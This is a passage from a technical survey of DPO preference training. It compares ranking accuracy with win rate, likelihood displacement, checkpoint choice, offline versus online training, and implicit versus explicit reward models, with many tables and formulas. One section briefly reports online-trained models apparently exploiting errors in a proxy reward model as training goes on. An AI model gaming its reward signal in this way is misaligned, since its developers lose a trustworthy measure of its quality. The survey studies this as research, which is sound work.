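$$\text{win rate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y),\, f(x,y)\big)$$

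When the trained model is very close to the reference model, the gain in win rate is therefore proportional to how well the implicit reward tracks quality across typical responses. As the model moves further away, the win rate comes to depend on a few responses with very large probability ratios, because these ratios grow exponentially with the log-ratio. A response with a log-ratio of 10 is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the reference model. A set of test pairs will almost certainly miss these few responses.

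This approximation holds only for tiny changes. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization* mentions stopping training at a square-root KL divergence of about 5.5 (a KL divergence of about 30) to avoid over-optimisation. At that distance, a typical response from the trained model is around $10^{13}$ times as probable as under the reference model. The formula can explain why the link should weaken as the model moves away from the reference, but it can't predict where the win rate will peak.

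Experiments by Zhang and Ranganath support the same conclusion. They calculated the win rate that a perfectly optimised DPO model should reach on OpenAssistant, a set of ranked chat responses, and compared it with the win rate of Pythia-2.8B. The model matched the prediction under strong regularisation, which keeps it close to its reference model, but fell short under weaker regularisation.

Length may account for part of the early agreement between accuracy and win rate. Rafailov and colleagues found that the length of a model's own summaries explained more of the variation in their implicit reward when the model was smaller or stayed closer to the reference model. Preferred responses in chat data are usually longer, and GPT-4 judges favour long answers. A model that was mainly learning to write longer responses could therefore improve on both measures. Chen and colleagues don't report length-controlled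 win rates, so their results can't rule this out.

These studies also define "distance" differently. Chen and colleagues measured how far the weights moved, while Rafailov and colleagues and He and colleagues used KL divergence. A small change in weights can alter the output a great deal, so a distance that is safe by one measure isn't necessarily safe by the other.

### Comparing models near their best

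If over-trained models break the link between accuracy and win rate, the link should be stronger among models whose developers stopped training at a good point. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) provide data to check this in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*. They trained three models on UltraFeedback with six methods each and chose the hyperparameters by win rate on an earlier version of AlpacaEval. N-DPO and N-SimPO are their own variants, while DPO+SFT and DPOP directly discourage a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The table gives accuracy on UltraFeedback's evaluation pairs and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for two of the models.

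| Method | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct: accuracy | Win rate | OLMo-7B-SFT: accuracy | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.7% | 21.7% | 71.1% | 9.0% |
| N-DPO | 77.2% | 25.0% | 73.3% | 9.9% |
| SimPO | 76.2% | 26.7% | 60.2% | 5.2% |
| N-SimPO | 75.8% | 25.5% | 65.1% | 8.7% |
| DPO+SFT | 37.7% | 4.1% | 59.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 61.9% | 15.9% | 67.0% | 4.4% |

The rank correlation between accuracy and win rate is 0.83 for both models. For the third, Mistral-7B-Instruct, it is 0.9 without N-DPO, whose printed accuracy of 94.28% matches one of the paper's win rates and is probably a misprint. These correlations are much higher than any in the TL;DR experiments, but each is calculated from only five or six points and depends heavily on the weakest methods. Accuracy was better at identifying the runs that had gone badly wrong than at ranking the good ones. Among the four best methods on Llama, the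 rank correlation is only 0.4.

Im and colleagues also scored every method with a length-normalised reward, which isn't the reward that ordinary DPO trains. This may have lowered the accuracy of some methods more than others. Accuracy above chance also didn't guarantee a higher win rate. OLMo trained with DPO+SFT ranked 59% of pairs correctly, but its win rate fell from 4.5% before training to 2.7% after.

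He and colleagues found another case in which accuracy and win rate diverge. They trained on 10, 30, 50 and 100% of HH-RLHF and retuned each method at each size. Accuracy on held-out pairs levelled off at about half the data, while win rate kept improving well beyond that. Two tuned models with the same accuracy can therefore differ in the quality of what they write, and distance alone doesn't explain the difference.

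*Thomson* (2026), a report on training the model of that name, describes two DPO stages meant to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Accuracy and reward margin rose during both. On held-out tasks, the final DPO checkpoint also earned more reward than the starting model, whether it had one attempt or several. The evaluation compared only the starting and final models, so it can't show whether an intermediate checkpoint would have done better.

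### When preferred responses become less likely

DPO often makes preferred responses less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked the probability of all 92,900 preferred summaries in the TL;DR training set while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After one epoch of DPO, many had become much less probable.

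Some decline is to be expected when the reference model has already learned to imitate the preferred responses, as in the TL;DR runs. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-ratio is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big)$$

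A KL divergence can't be negative, so under this approximation any change to the model lowers the average implicit reward of preferred responses. This divergence averages over the reference model's responses, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the trained model's. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rate against the square root of this divergence and again found a hump. Win rate rose at first as preferred responses became less likely, and fell only after their likelihood had dropped past a certain point. They concluded that some drop in likelihood is necessary for improvement.

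Im and colleagues offer a token-level explanation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO, the log-probability of most tokens had changed by less than 2.5, but that of the worst-affected token in a response had typically fallen by about 10. That drop alone makes the whole response about 22,000 times less probable. A model could therefore assign a far lower likelihood to a text because of one unusual word and still generate very similar answers without that word.

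*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites Ren and Sutherland's finding that lowering the probability of dispreferred responses concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most likely at each position. This can help when the model's most likely continuation is good, but it reinforces a poor one. In the paper's own runs, adding a supervised term on the preferred responses largely prevented their probability from declining, although there was no run without the term for comparison.

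The decline looks more harmful in reasoning tasks. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) reports that during DPO the margin grew while the reward for correct solutions fell, and attributes DPO's weaker results to that fall. A method that trained the model towards estimated values for its responses steadily raised the reward for correct solutions and performed better. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decline.

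### Choosing a checkpoint

Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, tested whether logged training metrics could guide the choice of checkpoint. The model, Qwen3.5-9B, handled 375 simulated customer-service tasks by talking to a user and calling software tools. Tang compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, found where they diverged, and paired the successful action with the failed one, producing 161 preference pairs. Tang then trained the model using 16 DPO configurations, varying $\beta$, the learning rate and the number of steps, and measured the reward each trained model earned on the tasks.

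Tang reports details for three of them. The dispreferred rewards below follow from subtracting the margin from the preferred reward.

| Configuration | Preferred reward | Dispreferred reward | Margin | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta$ = 0.20, 100 steps | +0.03 | −2.80 | 2.83 | 93% | Best overall reward |
| $\beta$ = 0.20, 150 steps | −0.28 | −4.21 | 3.93 | 91% | Reward on banking tasks fell to 0.01 |
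| $\beta$ = 0.15, 150 steps, higher learning rate | −1.16 | −6.21 | 5.05 | 94% | Lost earlier abilities on airline and retail tasks |

Accuracy was almost useless for choosing among the 16 configurations, since it ranged only from 91 to 94%, a difference of about five of the 161 pairs. The worst model had the largest margin. Tang concluded that the most useful signal across the configurations was a positive reward on the preferred response. Models whose reward stayed positive improved on the tasks, while those whose reward became negative lost earlier abilities.

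This seems to contradict Rafailov and colleagues, whose best models had already made preferred responses less likely. The difference in tasks may explain this. A post has many good summaries, so a model can favour a different wording and still summarise well. A customer-service agent often has only one correct action at a given point, and if that action loses probability, wrong ones are likely to gain it. Tang also didn't first fine-tune the model to imitate the preferred actions, so the argument that the average reward of those actions must fall doesn't directly apply.

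Repeated training on the same pairs may also matter. With at least eight pairs per update, the model had gone through Tang's data about five times after 100 steps and more than seven times after 150. The TL;DR runs used each pair at most once.

The ranking of the three configurations also matches how hard each one pushed the model away from its starting point. The preferred reward may therefore have mainly measured distance from that point, in which case zero is not a special threshold. A rule that favoured the smallest margin would have ranked the three models in the same order. In chat training, discarding every checkpoint with a negative preferred reward could eliminate the best ones.

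The size of the drop in the probability of preferred actions in Tang's worst model is also uncertain. Tang's formula for the reward leaves out $\beta$, so a logged reward of −1.16 would mean that preferred actions became about a third as probable as before. If the logged values include $\beta$, as TRL's do, preferred actions became about 2,300 times less probable.

Tang's evidence comes from one model, trained and evaluated on the same set of tasks. Adding DPO to the system raised its average reward from 0.338 to 0.355. Most of the gain came from airline and retail tasks, where DPO helped on 40 tasks and hurt on 25. Because Tang selected this model as the best of 16 on those same tasks, chance could explain much of the gain. The collapses in the other two configurations are harder to attribute to chance.

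Other researchers still choose checkpoints by the metrics that failed here. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) uses length-normalised implicit-reward accuracy on validation pairs as its main criterion. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) takes the DPO checkpoint with the largest reward margin, because it treats this as the point where the model discriminates best before its outputs lose their variety. Among Tang's three configurations, either the highest accuracy or the largest margin would have selected the model that lost its earlier abilities on airline and retail tasks.

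## Offline and on-policy training compared

Most of the training runs discussed so far used pairs collected in advance. In 2024, Tang and colleagues compared this offline training with an online version, in which the model keeps writing new responses to learn from. The offline-trained models ranked preference pairs more accurately, but the online-trained models wrote better responses.

### One loss, two sources of pairs

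The experiments used OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data sets, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel every pair. The golden model then replaced human judgement in both the training labels and the final evaluation, which removed a common complication, a mismatch between the training labels and the evaluator.

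The policies (the models being trained) had 770 million parameters. Each started from a supervised model fine-tuned on both responses in every pair, so the existing pairs resembled its own outputs. Offline training applied the IPO loss to the relabelled pairs, while online training applied it to pairs the policy had just generated. A 770-million-parameter "proxy" preference model, trained only on the relabelled offline data, labelled these new pairs, so online training used no golden judgements beyond those in the offline data.

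Win rate was measured by using the golden model to compare each policy's responses with those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts. For both kinds of training, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence from the starting model grew. At a given KL divergence, online policies generally did better, and their best win rate was higher on all four data sets. The difference was smaller for Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Poor tuning is unlikely to explain the offline deficit, because Tang and colleagues varied the learning rate, regularisation and training length for offline runs but kept one configuration for online runs.

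### Better classification, better performance

The earlier hypothesis is that more accurate classifiers write better answers. If so, offline policies would write worse answers because they classify less accurately than the proxy preference model.

The proxy models classified the training pairs more accurately than the offline policies did, reaching about 70–90% accuracy, while the policies peaked at around 70%. The proxy models were also more accurate on newly generated responses, although their accuracy fell as the online policy moved away from the original data.

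Ranking accuracy did not predict the quality of a policy's responses. Tang and colleagues measured how often each policy's implicit reward ranked the preferred response higher on 256 of the fixed preference pairs. Accuracy rose from chance to 60–70% for offline policies and stayed near or below 50% for online policies, yet the online policies had higher win rates. Among checkpoints from offline training, accuracy and win rate showed little correlation.

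The contrast between online and offline policies is stronger evidence than the missing correlation, because sampling error can't explain a gap of 10 to 20 points between them. A correlation could be hard to detect because each accuracy, measured on 256 pairs, has a standard error of about 3 points, and the offline checkpoints covered a range of only about 20 points. The plotted checkpoints also came from a single run per data set, and a win rate that rises and then falls can hide a relationship, as in the DPO runs described earlier.

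Online training does not optimise for classifying a fixed set of pairs. Tang and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that accuracy is harmful, even though pooling the online and offline results would make it look that way.

### How writing improves without better rankings

In online training, once the policy has learned to favour the better responses in one batch, it writes different responses, so the next pairs involve a different distinction. Tang and colleagues suggest that a model with limited capacity may therefore never become good at ranking any fixed set of pairs. Each update still moves probability towards whichever of the policy's current responses the scorer prefers.

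A small example shows how poorly ranking accuracy can reflect the quality of the responses a model writes. Suppose a prompt has an excellent, a fair and a poor response, and the starting model rarely writes the excellent one. The accuracies below are measured on pairs of different responses sampled from the starting model, and the judge always picks the better response.

| Model | Probability of excellent | Probability of fair | Probability of poor | Ranking accuracy | Win rate against starting model |
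|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.48 | – | 50% |
| After offline training | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 93% | 61% |
| After online training | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 14% | 93% |

About 86% of the test pairs compare the fair response with the poor one. The online model ranks these pairs wrongly because online training made the fair response 12 times less probable and the poor one only 8 times less. The model now rarely writes either response, so this mistake hardly affects its answers. The two would appear together in fewer than 0.5% of its new pairs, so further online training would have little chance to correct their order.

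Real training is much less extreme, but the log-probabilities in Tang and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. The preferred responses in the fixed pairs became less probable in all the runs, most of all in offline training. An online policy that moves probability away from old responses soon gets feedback on the new responses it writes, while an offline policy gets no feedback on its own responses.

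### Shuffled data, stronger data and larger models

To test whether online training does better simply because it provides a wider range of responses, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Training on them in random order gave little improvement over ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, where the result came close to online training. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavier shuffling did. Sampling therefore doesn't have to be exactly on-policy, but it matters that a policy is trained on pairs around the time when it might have generated them.

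Tang and colleagues also tried offline training on better responses. They took both responses in each pair from a finished online policy and had the golden model label them, but the trained policies were only slightly better than the supervised model. In theory, the optimal IPO policy should improve on the policy that generated the responses, but the trained policies remained far worse than it was. The theory assumes that the data cover every possible response, which no real data set does.

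Response pairs worked better when they were closer to the starting model's writing. Pairing a response from the starting model with one from an online policy after 800 steps worked better than pairing responses from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. The original pairs, which already resembled the starting model's writing, were also hard to improve on. Increasing the contrast between the two responses did not help by itself.

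Policies with 3 and 11 billion parameters reached higher win rates, but the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as models grew. On two of the three tasks tested, training on shuffled online data caught up with online training faster, so the exact order of the data may matter less for larger models. Order also mattered less when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response of each pair. Online training still generally beat offline training on the original data, but training on shuffled online data did about as well as online training. The sensitivity to order may therefore come partly from losses that lower the probability of one response while raising that of another.

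### Later comparisons

The gap in writing performance between offline and on-policy training can be large at 8 billion parameters. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generated the training responses. The results below use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

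| Training | Length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| Offline, no updates | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| Update every 10 steps | 81.6% | 61.1 |
| Update every step | 83.1% | 62.8 |

Even the offline pairs came from the starting model, and the same explicit reward model scored the responses in all conditions. The main difference was therefore refreshing the responses, which added about 30 points to the win rate. Updating every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating every step, much as light shuffling did little harm in the 2024 experiments.

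The benefit of on-policy data depends on the model and the stage of training. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) compared responses from UltraFeedback with responses from the model in training, using PairRM to label both. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on-policy data raised the length-controlled win rate by 9.5 points and offline data by 3.1. For Zephyr-7B, which started from a weaker supervised model, offline data added 12.7 points and on-policy data 5.6. After a first round of training on offline data, on-policy data added 12.5 points and offline data 3.0. Phi-2, a smaller model, got slightly worse with on-policy data.

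Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs diverse examples and later benefits more from high-quality ones. This seems plausible, since a model that rarely writes good answers will produce few useful comparisons. Their evidence for exactly two stages is weaker, because the models also differ in size and previous training.

In 2026, He and colleagues found no consistent advantage for online training of Qwen2.5-7B. On HH-RLHF, their GPT-5.2 judge gave the offline versions of DPO, IPO and SimPO win rates 1 to 3 points higher than the online ones, while a separate reward model scored the online versions higher. On UltraFeedback, online DPO was within a point of offline DPO, and online IPO and SimPO were about 2 points ahead of their offline versions. At small KL divergences, offline DPO beat GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to each prompt. Tang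 and colleagues had found the opposite pattern with IPO.

Label noise may explain part of this disagreement. A proxy can probably learn a golden model's consistent labels better than inconsistent human ones. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested the effect of noise directly. With clean labels, iterative DPO, which generates new pairs in rounds, had an average win rate of 72.7%, against 63.3% for offline DPO. When they flipped 30% of the labels, the lead shrank to 5 points. With 45% flipped, iterative DPO fell to 11.3% and offline DPO to 37.6%.

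He and colleagues also saw online-trained models fall below 50% accuracy on held-out human pairs as KL divergence grew, which they interpret as a sign that the models were exploiting errors in the proxy. Tang and colleagues attribute similarly low accuracy to the changing training pairs, and their policies still wrote better responses. These explanations can't be distinguished by accuracy alone. In He and colleagues' GRPO run, the win rate kept rising with the proxy's reward over the range they tested, so low accuracy without a matching fall in win rate would be weak evidence of harm.

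### What causes the gap

In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically why new samples help. Each sufficiently large batch moves the policy closer to its target, so the next batch contains more comparisons relevant to that target. In their simplified model, on-policy training reaches an error $\varepsilon$ with a number of samples proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. An offline learner needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 4.6 and 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

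However, Kim and colleagues assume that every new pair gets a label drawn from the true preferences. In the 2024 experiments, a proxy trained on the old pairs labelled the new ones, so the new samples could not add information about the golden model's preferences.

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to explanations based on on-policy sampling alone. They proved that online and offline training give the same result under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same reward functions as the policy. They then tested this prediction on TL;DR summaries with Pythia models, using DPO for both methods. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, scored them with a reward model trained on the original pairs, and kept the best and worst. Contrary to the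 prediction, online training was 10 to 12 points ahead, whether they used all the preference data or only a fraction of it.

They argue that online training does better because judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from the preference pairs, and online training then only has to find a policy that does well under that rule. If so, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases. With two-word summaries, online training gained about 1 point at most. It gained nothing with a reward based on word overlap with a reference summary, which a judge can't compute without effectively knowing the answer.

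These tests support the explanation, but they don't show that sampling is unimportant, because new samples can help an optimiser use information it already has. Swamy and colleagues tried to rule this out by nearly tripling the number of prompts, which barely helped, but all the additional responses came from the same fixed policy. Tang and colleagues' shuffled data are harder to reconcile with an explanation based only on the scorer, because offline training on those pairs usually did worse than the online run even though the proxy labels were the same.

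Zhang and colleagues also attribute much of the gap to the explicit preference model. In their experiments with Pythia models on HH-RLHF, it matched the true preference probabilities better than DPO's implicit reward did. They then used its probabilities as softer training labels for DPO, without generating any new responses. This raised the average win rate from 63.3% to 68.0%, about halfway to iterative DPO's 72.7%. It also raised implicit-reward accuracy, so accuracy and response quality can improve together when only the labels improve.

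They say that earlier work, including Tang and colleagues' 2024 study, overlooked the quality of the reward model. This is only partly fair, because Tang and colleagues did measure the proxy's accuracy. But they compared each policy's accuracy with its win rate, which doesn't test whether a better labeller would help. A better labeller can't explain the 30-point gap in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, though, because both kinds of training used the same labeller. Labelling and sampling probably both contribute, in proportions that vary with the set-up.

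Theory also suggests that the best method may depend on the model. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025), online DPO can beat both offline DPO and RLHF when the reward model and policy are limited in the same way. If the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour, online DPO may be no better than offline DPO, and both may do worse than RLHF.

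### Choosing the evaluation pairs

Accuracy on fixed, held-out pairs can show whether offline training is learning the distinctions in its data. But it is a poor way to compare an offline model with an online one, because only the offline model trained on similar pairs. Selecting the most accurate of Tang and colleagues' policies would have meant choosing an offline one that wrote less well than its online counterpart.

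Ranking accuracy on pairs sampled from the starting model is more closely tied to win rate early in training, as the theory section showed. A developer can label these pairs once and reuse them for every checkpoint, but they become less informative as the model moves away from its starting point. In the example above, the online model misranked 86% of them.

Pairs sampled from the current model answer a different question, which is whether its implicit reward still contains useful guidance. Suppose the model went slightly further in the direction it has already moved, by multiplying each response's probability by $\rho_\theta^{\,\varepsilon}$ and rescaling. If $f(x,y)$ is the chance that a response beats a fixed baseline, the win rate would initially change at the rate

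$$\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big(\log\rho_\theta(x,y),\, f(x,y)\big)$$

If the implicit reward no longer distinguishes the model's own better responses from its worse ones, this covariance is close to zero and moving further brings little benefit. Tang and colleagues found that their policies, including the online ones, ranked their own samples no better than chance, and concluded that all of them were far from the theoretical optimum. Near-chance accuracy could also mean that a policy had reached the peak of the win-rate curve, where moving further in the same direction brings no gain.

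This test needs new labels for every checkpoint, so it saves little effort compared with measuring win rate directly. It is more useful for diagnosing why a run has stopped improving than for replacing the win rate.

If a model will be used to select among existing answers, the evaluation pairs should resemble those answers. Zhang and colleagues tested selection directly by having each scorer pick the best and worst of 2 to 16 generated responses. Ordinary held-out pairs can also be informative. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the scorers that did better on held-out preference data also selected better summaries from large sets of candidates, even though the candidates came from a different source.

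## Implicit and explicit reward models compared

A DPO-trained model can score text as well as write it. Developers can use the scores to choose the best of several answers or to label new training pairs, if the implicit reward stays accurate on text unlike the training data. The natural baseline is an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar data

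Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or votes from Chatbot Arena. They repeated each run with three random seeds. They measured ranking accuracy on held-out pairs from the training source and on five other data sets, which included summaries and long answers to questions. They tuned the two kinds of model separately and settled on one pass through the data for the explicit models and two for DPO.

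The table averages their results over the three models.

| Training data | Implicit, same source | Explicit, same source | Implicit, other sources | Explicit, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

The explicit model was ahead in 52% of comparisons on the training source, practically a tie, and in more than 90% on the other sources. Lin and colleagues put the implicit reward's deficit under distribution shift (test data that differ from the training data) at 3% on average and 7% at most.

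Both kinds lost much more accuracy than that when the data changed, an average of about 13 points for implicit rewards and 10 for explicit ones. A good score on one test set is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on another for either kind, and only slightly poorer for the implicit reward.

The explicit models' lead was also less consistent on individual test sets. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was ahead in 4 of 15 combinations of training data and unfamiliar test data, by at most 1.3 points. The explicit model's largest lead was 5 points.

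Data sets from different sources differ in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. For new prompts, they trained Gemma-2B on summaries of Reddit posts and tested it on summaries of news articles. For new responses, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B answer them and GPT-4 label the answers. The explicit model did better in both tests.

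A comparison from 2026 shows a larger gap at 8 billion parameters. *RMGAP* tests whether a reward model can pick the response whose style suits the prompt, such as a terse legal definition or a casual explanation for teenagers. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly, against 55.4% for the implicit reward of a DPO-trained model with the same base. The explicit model picked the best of four responses 39.3% of the time and the implicit reward did so 31.1% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. These are released models, so differences in training data may account for some of the gap.

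### What one training step changes

The two kinds of reward use the same network in different ways. At each token, a language model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden representation. An explicit reward model computes its reward by multiplying the representation $h_{x,y}$ of the prompt and finished response by a list of learned weights. An implicit reward depends on the probability of every token in the response. The model computes each probability from the representation of the text before that token, using a separate list of weights for each token in its vocabulary.

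In their 2025 study of implicit rewards, Razin and colleagues worked out how a training step on one pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They simplified the problem by keeping the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the final weights. For an explicit reward model, the change is

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\; h_{x,y_w} - h_{x,y_l} \big\rangle$$

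Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g$ is the pair's weight in the gradient, as in the DPO loss. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The new response therefore gains reward if its representation is closer to the preferred response's than to the dispreferred one's. Its exact words affect its reward only through the representation, which tends to reflect meaning.

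For an implicit reward, the change compares every token of the new response with every token of the training responses. Ignoring terms of order $\eta^2$, it is

$$\Delta \hat r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \big[ S(y_w) - S(y_l) \big], \qquad S(y) = \sum_{k,l} c_{k,l}(y)\, \big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y_{<k}},\, h_{x,y_{<l}} \big\rangle$$

$$c_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - \pi_\theta(\bar y_k \mid x,y_{<l}) - \pi_\theta(y_l \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k}) + \sum_v \pi_\theta(v \mid \bar x,\bar y_{<k})\,\pi_\theta(v \mid x,y_{<l})$$

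The coefficient $c_{k,l}$ is positive when the two tokens are the same. When they differ, it can be negative, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place, as synonyms often are. Rewarding one wording can therefore lower the reward of another with the same meaning.

Suppose a model answers a question with one of four words, and its only training pair has "Yes" as the preferred answer and "No" as the rejected one. The starting probabilities and representations below are invented, and the changes are shown without their common factors.

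| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit reward | Representation | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.4 | +0.8 | (1, 0) | +2.0 |
| Sure | 0.3 | −0.2 | (0.9, 0.4) | +1.8 |
| No | 0.2 | −1.2 | (−1, 0) | −2.0 |
| Nope | 0.1 | −0.2 | (−0.8, 0.5) | −1.6 |

The explicit reward model learns to prefer "Sure" to "Nope" without having seen either, because the representation of "Sure" resembles that of "Yes" and the representation of "Nope" resembles that of "No". The implicit reward changes by the same amount for "Sure" and "Nope", because the training step raises the model's internal score for "Yes", lowers the score for "No" and leaves the other two scores unchanged. Converting the scores to probabilities then shifts all four log-probabilities by the same amount.

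Razin and colleagues proved a general version of this result for one-token responses. When representations are fixed, an implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the direction in representation space that best separates the training responses also separates the new ones.

A model whose implicit reward ranks new wordings poorly can still write well. If the training step raises the score for "Yes" by 1 and lowers the score for "No" by 1, the chance that the model answers "Yes" or "Sure" rises from 70% to 89%. "Sure" loses probability, but mostly to "Yes", which is equally good. The implicit reward still doesn't distinguish "Sure" from "Nope", so a test on that pair wouldn't detect the improvement.

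Zhang and colleagues offer a complementary explanation, which is that the implicit reward is more flexible. In their Pythia models, the explicit reward adds one weight for each number in the hidden representation, while the implicit reward uses that many weights for every token in the vocabulary. When they randomly flipped preference labels, the implicit reward memorised the labels completely, whereas an explicit model with the same backbone and optimisation stayed at chance. High accuracy on the training pairs is therefore weak evidence that an implicit reward has learned anything general. An explicit model might also memorise the labels if it is trained for longer and the whole network can change.

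They also derived an upper bound on the error in the learned preference probabilities. The bound grows with the logarithm of the number of functions the model can represent and is inversely proportional to the number of pairs, so it is looser for a more flexible model. This is consistent with their results, but a looser bound doesn't prove that the actual error is larger.

### New wording and new subjects

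To test the effect of wording, Razin and colleagues used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses expressing agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, this time updating the whole network. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrased responses, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit rewards' accuracy fell to about 2%.

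An accuracy of 2% is far below chance, so the implicit rewards almost completely reversed the correct order. Negative coefficients could cause this, because training then lowers the implicit rewards of paraphrases of the preferred responses and raises those of paraphrases of the dispreferred ones. But the test is extreme, since a model trained on only eight responses can easily rely on their exact words.

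Razin and colleagues then used more varied data with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For chat, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on responses that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. They also tested on mathematics and code. For mathematics, they trained on RewardMATH, a set of correct and incorrect solutions, and used the mathematics pairs from RewardBench to test the effect of a change in wording.

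| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

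The mathematics results fit the theory well. Implicit rewards were almost perfect on familiar-looking solutions and near chance on solutions from another source, while the explicit models lost no accuracy. The chat results are less clear. Rewording and translation lowered the explicit models' accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit rewards' by 4.4, so the gap between them narrowed. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out chat responses already differ in wording from the training responses, which would explain why the implicit rewards were 10.6 points behind before any paraphrasing.

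The gap on held-out chat data is larger than the one Lin and colleagues found. Their explicit models trained on UltraFeedback led the implicit ones by less than 3 points on its held-out pairs. The two studies used different models and training settings, so the size of the gap probably depends on those choices.

The results also conflict on how well the two kinds of reward model generalise to new subjects. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, implicit rewards trained on UltraFeedback were about 10 points more accurate than explicit ones on mathematics and code. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, which also cover mathematics and code. After training on UltraFeedback, the explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit one 71.7%, but after training on Chatbot Arena votes, the explicit model scored 62.0% and the implicit one 73.6%. It is therefore unclear when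 implicit rewards generalise better to a new subject, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason for their result to future work.

The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment contradicts another explanation for the explicit models' advantage, that an implicit reward must learn to write good answers before it can recognise them. Other experiments used explicit models trained on the representations of every token in the response, rather than only the last, and implicit rewards trained without a reference model. Neither change accounted for the gap.

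### Labelling new responses

Ranking accuracy affects a model's writing most directly when the rankings are used as training labels. In each round of iterative DPO, developers score several of the current model's responses to each prompt and pair the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. The scores can come from an explicit reward model or from the DPO-trained model's implicit reward.

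Lin and colleagues compared implicit and explicit reward models using Gemma-2B in 2024. They trained both on UltraFeedback, then sampled eight responses to each prompt in a separate set. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Source of labels | Starting model | After first DPO | After one round of new labels | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit reward model | 5.88% | 10.09% | 13.56% | 13.86% |
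| Implicit reward | 5.88% | 10.09% | 11.02% | 11.13% |

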